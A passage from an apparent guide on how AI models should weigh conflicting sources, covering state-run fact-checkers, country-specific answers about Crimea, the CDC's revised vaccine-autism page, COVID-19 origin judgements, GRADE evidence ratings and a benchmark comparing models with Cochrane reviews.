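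A censored model's refusal or omission is not evidence about the facts. Agreement between models from two countries may not be evidence either, because a model from one country may also censor topics sensitive to the other. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) cites journalists' tests in which Russian models censored answers about Chinese politics as well as the war in Ukraine, and Chinese models restricted discussion of Russian politics.

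### When governments run the fact-checkers

Governments now publish their own fact-checks, so finding one may not settle a dispute between states. Asmolov describes War on Fakes, a Russian state-backed project that endorses claims matching the official account and dismisses others as manipulation. Russia also sponsors a Global Fact-Checking Network, whose name resembles that of the independent International Fact-Checking Network. A model that relied on the "fact-checking" label would treat both networks as neutral, and one that counted fact-checks would favour whichever government published more.

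Even an accurate fact-check can mislead. In Iran, fact-checkers linked to the government presented AI-altered protest images as proof that the protests were staged. The images may well have been altered, but that doesn't establish whether people protested. A model should therefore separate what a fact-check has established from what its publisher concludes.

A model should judge a fact-checker less by its label than by whether it shows its evidence and whether others can check that evidence independently. It also helps to know whether the organisation ever corrects its own government. If it never does, a model should still consider its evidence but give its verdict little weight.

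Asmolov proposes that AI should focus less on declaring claims true or false and more on showing how different sides see an event. Answers would have layers that separate verified facts from contested interpretations and the assumptions behind them. Asmolov says that this doesn't make all claims equally valid, and that the idea is largely untested. The approach would suit Crimea, where control is a verified fact and the legal force of the referendum is contested. But a government would want to move inconvenient facts into the contested layer. If Russia's denial were enough to classify the shelling of the monastery as an interpretation, the layers would produce false balance.

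### Should the answer depend on the user's country?

There are good reasons to adapt an answer to the user. People want place names they recognise, and travellers need to know the rules that apply to their passport. Online maps already show some borders differently to viewers in different countries, partly because local laws require it. Another argument is that adapting answers would counter Western dominance. BRICS, a group of emerging economies including China, Russia and India, has called for national AI models for this purpose in its declarations, and supporters say such models would protect against cultural uniformity.

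Gazzetta's *Meet AIdas, our prototype AI bias training tool* observes that most models rely on Wikipedia and international media when they answer questions about contested events, and calls this "Western-led retrieval infrastructure". These sources may make answers feel balanced, but a reader in a country they cover badly could reasonably want others.

The case against giving different users different answers is strongest for facts. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch accept that a model might adapt to cultural norms, but argue that giving people different facts about a border deepens the divisions between them. Cultures can differ in their wedding customs without conflict, but two states' claims to the same land can't both succeed. If every country had a model that confirmed its own claims, people on each side would find it harder to understand why the other disagreed.

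Language and location are also poor guides to what a person believes or needs. Many Ukrainians speak Russian, and a user in Moscow may be looking for the account that state television leaves out. A model that used either to guess users' loyalties, and adjusted its answers to match, would often guess wrong and leave out information that some users wanted.

It makes sense for a model to adapt its language, place names, practical advice and amount of background to the user, while keeping the same account of who controls the land, who claims it and who recognises each claim. Developers could test this by asking about Crimea in Russian, Ukrainian and English, translating the answers into one language, and checking whether those facts differ. If a local law forbids a company to give part of the answer, the model should, if it can, tell the user that something is missing rather than substitute the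 government's version.

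## How should a model answer when health evidence or health authorities conflict?

When a health authority contradicts strong research, a model should follow the research and tell the user the authority's position. When the evidence is too weak for a firm conclusion, the model should report who believes what and how sure they are. When health advice only appears to conflict because the documents are about different groups of patients, the model should state the general advice and its exceptions.

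### Vaccines and autism

For years the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told the public that vaccines do not cause autism. It changed its position on November 19, 2025, as reported in The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims*. The table compares the December 2024 and revised versions of the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines*.

| Subject | December 2024 | After the change |
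|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Studies have shown no link | "Vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, because studies have not ruled out a link |
| Measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine | It does not increase the risk of autism | Reviews found strong evidence of no association, but the studies are observational and have flaws |
| Other vaccines for infants | Children with and without autism had received the same total amount of antigens, the substances that trigger an immune response | No studies support the claim that these vaccines do not cause autism |
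| Ingredients | No link with any ingredient | Aluminium needs further investigation |

The revised page kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism". A footnote explained that the CDC had kept it because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate health committee. Other pages from the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration still stated that studies show no link, according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025).

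Medical organizations objected immediately. Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) quotes the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics citing more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, which covered over 5.6 million people in seven countries. In the American College of Physicians' *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025), groups representing autistic people, families, doctors and public health workers called the idea of a link disproven. The health department replied to reporters by repeating the new wording.

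The CDC edited the page again in July 2026, and Cassidy then agreed to support the nominee for CDC director. But Funk (2026) reported in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* that the agency still described the claim that vaccines do not cause autism as not evidence-based. In August, President Trump ordered changes to childhood vaccination and publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism. Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that, at that point, research led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had found no evidence of a link.

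### What the revised page gets right and wrong

The CDC's revised page is partly accurate. Scientists have studied the MMR vaccine much more closely than some other vaccines. The page correctly quotes reviews from 2012, 2014 and 2021 that found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A model would be overstating the evidence if it claimed that the case against a link with autism is equally strong for every vaccine.

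But a shortage of studies on one vaccine is not evidence that it causes harm. The antigen study on the old page also counts against a link, because it covered exposure from all the vaccines children received in their first two years. The CDC left that study out of the new version.

The demand that studies "rule out" a link is also impossible to meet. Suppose a large study estimates that vaccinated children develop autism at 0.95 to 1.05 times the rate of other children. If 3% of children are autistic, the top of that range would mean 15 extra cases per 10,000 children. The study can't exclude an increase that small, but it makes a large one very unlikely.

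The positive evidence on the page is weak. The CDC cites a large Danish study of aluminium in vaccines that found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders, then picks out from its supplementary tables a higher risk of Asperger's syndrome in one group. Even if there are no real effects, a study that makes 100 comparisons will produce about five "significant" results by chance. The CDC also cites a study in which parents of newborns vaccinated against hepatitis B reported autism three times as often, but the government's own reviewers had judged that evidence insufficient.

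The CDC handled an awkward result better on the old page. A 2004 CDC study had found that vaccination between the ages of two and three was slightly more common among autistic children. The CDC reported this and gave the researchers' explanation that special education preschools required vaccination. Readers could see both the association and a reason it might not be causal.

### Why "follow official sources" fails here

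Relying on official sources for health questions is usually a good rule for a model, since health agencies employ experts and most people can't read the studies themselves. But a model that followed this rule and consulted the CDC would have changed its answer on November 19, although no new study had shown that vaccines cause autism. The rule also would have given it no way to choose between the CDC's revised page and the agency's other pages.

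Preferring the newest source makes the problem worse. A model may have learned the old page in training and find the new one in a search, which looks like an ordinary case of outdated information. But a newer count of people who have visited the space station is right because the facts changed, while here only the agency's statement changed.

Models may be especially likely to make this mistake, because most models tested with invented facts ranked government agencies above other sources. The small models in Cheon's experiment did not switch to false balance when users were sceptical, but they had no government page that supported the sceptic.

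How much a model should rely on a health authority depends on what the user wants to know. The CDC is the right source for what the CDC recommends, and often for case counts and product recalls. Its statement on whether a vaccine causes a condition is a summary of evidence that others can check. If the summary changes, the model should look for the evidence behind the change and compare the agency's conclusion with those of medical societies and health agencies in other countries.

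An answer to "Do vaccines cause autism?" could read:

> No, the evidence is strongly against vaccines causing autism. Dozens of studies covering millions of children have found no link. The evidence against a link is strongest for the MMR vaccine, and there are fewer studies of some other individual vaccines. Since November 2025 the CDC's website has stated that studies have not ruled out a link. The CDC did not base this on a study showing that vaccines cause autism, and major medical organisations reject the change.

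The answer mentions the CDC because many parents will see its page and wonder why the two differ. It puts the conclusion first because Koehler's experiments suggest that a vivid opposing claim can make readers underestimate a consensus.

Developers could test a model by asking it the same question three times, giving it the old page, the new page or no page. The model should change how it describes the CDC's position, but not its conclusion about autism. Developers should also try giving it an invented report of a large, well-run study that finds a link, to check that the model would respond to real evidence rather than just repeat a memorised answer.

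### Where did COVID-19 come from?

Questions about the origin of the virus that causes COVID-19 need a different kind of answer because the evidence is incomplete. US intelligence agencies have studied the origin for years and still disagree. Their published or reported judgements as of January 2025 were as follows.

| Most likely origin | Who holds this view | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Natural exposure to an infected animal | The National Intelligence Council and four agencies | Low |
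| A laboratory-related incident | FBI | Moderate |
| A laboratory-related incident | Department of Energy, CIA | Low |
| No judgement | One agency | None stated |

In intelligence reports, confidence is separate from likelihood. An agency that finds one explanation "more likely" with low confidence favors it based on information that is fragmentary, poorly corroborated or of doubtful reliability. Suppose two analysts each think a laboratory incident is 60% likely. The analyst with high confidence would expect new information to change that estimate only a little, while the one with low confidence might move to 30% or 80% after a single good document.

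The headline "CIA says COVID came from a lab" leaves out that the CIA has low confidence in this judgement. A model that repeated the headline would make the CIA sound far more certain than it is. The CIA was undecided until January 2025 and changed its view after re-examining existing intelligence. A model would also mislead readers if it presented "low confidence" as a low probability, because the phrase describes the quality of the evidence.

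Counting agencies is not much better. The table has five bodies for an animal origin and three for a laboratory incident, but the agencies share much of their information, so their conclusions are not independent. Intelligence is also not the only relevant evidence. Many virologists favour an animal origin because early known cases clustered around a market in Wuhan that sold live animals. In June 2025 an expert group advising the World Health Organization (WHO) found that the available evidence pointed towards an animal origin, but said it could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory leak because China had not provided the information it had asked for.

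A useful answer gives each judgement with its date and its confidence:

> Nobody has established where the virus came from. It may have spread to people from an infected animal or through a laboratory-related incident. US intelligence agencies are divided, and most hold their views with low confidence. In January 2025 the CIA joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in favouring a laboratory incident, while five other bodies favoured an animal origin. A WHO expert group found in June 2025 that the available evidence pointed towards an animal origin, but it could not rule out a leak because China had withheld information.

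A flat "nobody knows" would be true, but the reader would not learn what the possibilities are or what information is missing.

A government can present a conclusion more confidently than the officials who studied the question did. In April 2025 the White House replaced a government website about COVID-19 with a page presenting a laboratory leak as the virus's true origin, although the CIA had reached that view with low confidence three months earlier. A model should attribute this position to the White House and give the intelligence agencies' confidence levels alongside it.

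### "Should we all get vaccinated?"

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the MMR vaccine during a measles outbreak, and its search finds three documents. One recommends the vaccine for children and for adults without immunity. Another warns that pregnant women and people with severely weakened immune systems should not have it, because it contains live, weakened viruses. The third advises against it for anyone who has had a severe allergic reaction to an earlier dose or to one of its ingredients.

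A model looking for disagreement might reply that experts are divided over whether everyone should be vaccinated. But one doctor could sign all three documents. In the categories of Cattan and colleagues this is complementary information, and a good answer combines it:

> Most people should be vaccinated against measles if they aren't already immune. Some people should not have the MMR vaccine, including pregnant women, people with severely weakened immune systems, and anyone who has had a severe allergic reaction to it or its ingredients. Anyone who might be in one of these groups should ask a doctor first.

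A model that leaves out the exceptions to measles vaccination advice could harm a pregnant reader, but presenting them as a debate could discourage other readers from getting vaccinated. The exceptions are a reason for others to get vaccinated, since people who can't have the vaccine depend on those around them not catching measles.

The model also has to check whether the question is ambiguous. "We" might mean a family with a newborn or a group of healthy students, and the user might have meant a different vaccine. If the conversation doesn't make this clear, the model can answer for the most likely meaning and ask about whatever is still unclear.

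Real conflicts can occur alongside apparent ones. After the president's order in August 2026, a federal recommendation on childhood vaccines may differ from a medical society's. If one body says a healthy two-year-old should have a particular vaccine and the other says the same child doesn't need it, they can't both be right. The model should then name both bodies and compare their reasons, as in the case of autism.

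### How GRADE rates evidence

Doctors who write guidelines also have to decide how much to trust a set of studies. Many of them use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. Raters assess all the evidence on one outcome together, so a single treatment can have high-certainty evidence that it lowers blood pressure and low-certainty evidence that it prevents strokes.

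| Certainty | What it means | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely close to the estimate | "reduces" |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate | "probably reduces" |
| Low | The true effect may differ substantially | "may reduce" |
| Very low | The true effect probably differs substantially | "the evidence is very uncertain" |

Evidence from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers only record what happens, traditionally starts at low. Raters then lower the rating by one or two levels for each serious problem they find:

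- **Risk of bias.** The studies had design flaws, such as many patients dropping out.
- **Inconsistency.** The studies found different effects, and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness.** The patients, treatments or outcomes differ from the ones in question.
- **Imprecision.** The range of plausible effects is wide.
- **Publication bias.** Studies with disappointing results may be missing.

Reviewers can raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is very large, if larger doses have larger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

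A Cochrane review of cholera vaccines provides an example. Cochrane is an organisation that produces systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the studies on a question. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the review's main results. After two years, two trials with 168,540 participants gave a risk ratio of 0.36 for two doses of the vaccine Shanchol, meaning that vaccinated people were 64% less likely to get cholera than the others. The 95% confidence interval was 0.16 to 0.81, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 84%.

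The certainty rating starts at high because these were randomised trials. They studied the patients and outcome of interest, so there is no reason to lower it for indirectness. The interval is very wide for such large trials, which suggests that cholera was rare, that the two trials found rather different effects, or both. A rater could lower the certainty by one level for this, but should not count the interval twice, as both inconsistency and imprecision. If nothing else is wrong, the certainty is moderate. The Cochrane review also rated it moderate, though its abstract doesn't give the reason. A model could then write that two doses "probably reduce" cases over two years by about 64%, and give the range.

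The same review gave the evidence at one year a high rating. The estimated reduction was smaller, at 37%, but the interval was narrower (15% to 53%). So a higher rating means the estimate is more trustworthy, not that the treatment works better.

### How a model could use GRADE

A model should first look for an existing GRADE rating, because Cochrane and guideline groups have already rated the evidence for many treatments. If it finds none, it can apply GRADE's steps to the studies it has and show its reasons. If a small trial with many dropouts found a benefit and a large, careful one found none, the model would have to explain why the large trial deserves more weight, rather than just count the studies and report a tie.

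However, GRADE can create false doubt when applied mechanically. The research on MMR and autism is observational, since it would be unethical to withhold the vaccine from randomly chosen children, so under the traditional rule its rating starts at low. Two of the three reasons for raising a rating require an effect, and this research found none. A model might conclude that MMR "may not" cause autism, which badly understates what is known. Even the CDC acknowledges that expert reviewers judged the strength of this evidence to be high. Newer GRADE guidance partly solves the problem by letting observational evidence start at high if raters use a more demanding check for bias.

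GRADE also doesn't suit every question. It was designed mainly to assess evidence about the effects of treatments and exposures, and it has no obvious way to rate an intelligence report about a laboratory in Wuhan.

### Do models reach the conclusions of systematic reviews?

Polzak and colleagues tested this with MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions based on 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question is about how two treatments compare on one outcome. For example, one question is whether closing a hole in the heart with a device prevents more strokes than medicine does (the review found no difference). The model read the studies behind the review's conclusion, but not the review itself, and chose from five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data.

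The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 matched them 60.4%. Models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", because they tended to pick a more definite answer that looked plausible. Accuracy fell as the texts got longer, and extra training on medical material didn't help.

DeepSeek V3 was right on 92.5% of questions when every study, read alone, pointed to the reviewers' conclusion, but on only 41.2% when none did. Reviewers can reach a conclusion that no single study supports by combining the studies' results. Suppose four equally large trials each estimate a risk ratio of 0.80 with an interval from 0.62 to 1.03. Each trial alone is inconclusive because its interval includes 1. Combined, they give the same estimate with an interval from about 0.70 to 0.91, which is good evidence of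 a benefit. In other cases, every study reports a benefit, but the reviewers find the studies too flawed to trust.

Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scientific scepticism towards weak studies. The contrast between 92.5% and 41.2% supports this less than it seems to, because DeepSeek V3 decided whether each study agreed with the review. If it misread a study, it would probably record a disagreement and then get the main question wrong for the same reason. The models also had the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles, whereas the Cochrane reviewers could check the full papers for flaws that abstracts often don't mention.

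The difficulty with uncertain effects is the stronger evidence of overconfidence because it doesn't depend on DeepSeek's labels. Polzak and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to summarise each study's design and population and grade its evidence. Models still did worse when fewer of the studies agreed with the review. Having the grading rules is apparently not enough if a model can't apply them well or the grade doesn't affect its conclusion.

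These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may score much higher. The test also gave models the right studies, so it did not measure whether they could find them. It included only reviews with 12 or fewer references, and larger reviews would probably have been harder.

### False certainty and false doubt

A model can harm people by stating a weak claim firmly or by casting doubt on a strong one. A patient might replace an effective treatment with one supported by a small, flawed trial. A parent might delay a child's measles vaccination because a chatbot described the vaccine's safety as debated, and that child and others could catch the disease.

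A simple calculation shows when each mistake is worse. Let p be the chance that a claim is wrong, C the harm of stating it flatly if it is wrong, and D the harm of casting doubt on it if it is right. A flat statement does less harm on average when

pC < (1 − p)D.

Suppose that false certainty is ten times as harmful as false doubt, so C is 10 and D is 1. If there is a 1% chance that the claim that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism is wrong, the expected harm is 0.10 from stating it flatly and 0.99 from casting doubt on it. For a dietary supplement with a 60% chance of not working, the expected harm is 6 from recommending it flatly and 0.4 from casting doubt on it, so the model should not recommend it flatly. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why caution isn't always the safer choice, even when false certainty is much more harmful than false doubt.

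A model shouldn't use this calculation to decide how strong to say the evidence is. On its revised page, the CDC alleges that health agencies used the old wording to prevent vaccine hesitancy. A model that exaggerated the evidence for that purpose would deserve the same criticism. A parent who later learned how few studies exist of some infant vaccines might also stop believing the rest of the answer.

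Possible harm should affect what the answer emphasises and what practical advice it gives. If a cancer patient asks about replacing chemotherapy with an untested diet, the model should begin with the danger of stopping treatment rather than a survey of the evidence on diets. If a parent asks about the MMR vaccine during an outbreak, the answer should mention that waiting leaves the child unprotected.
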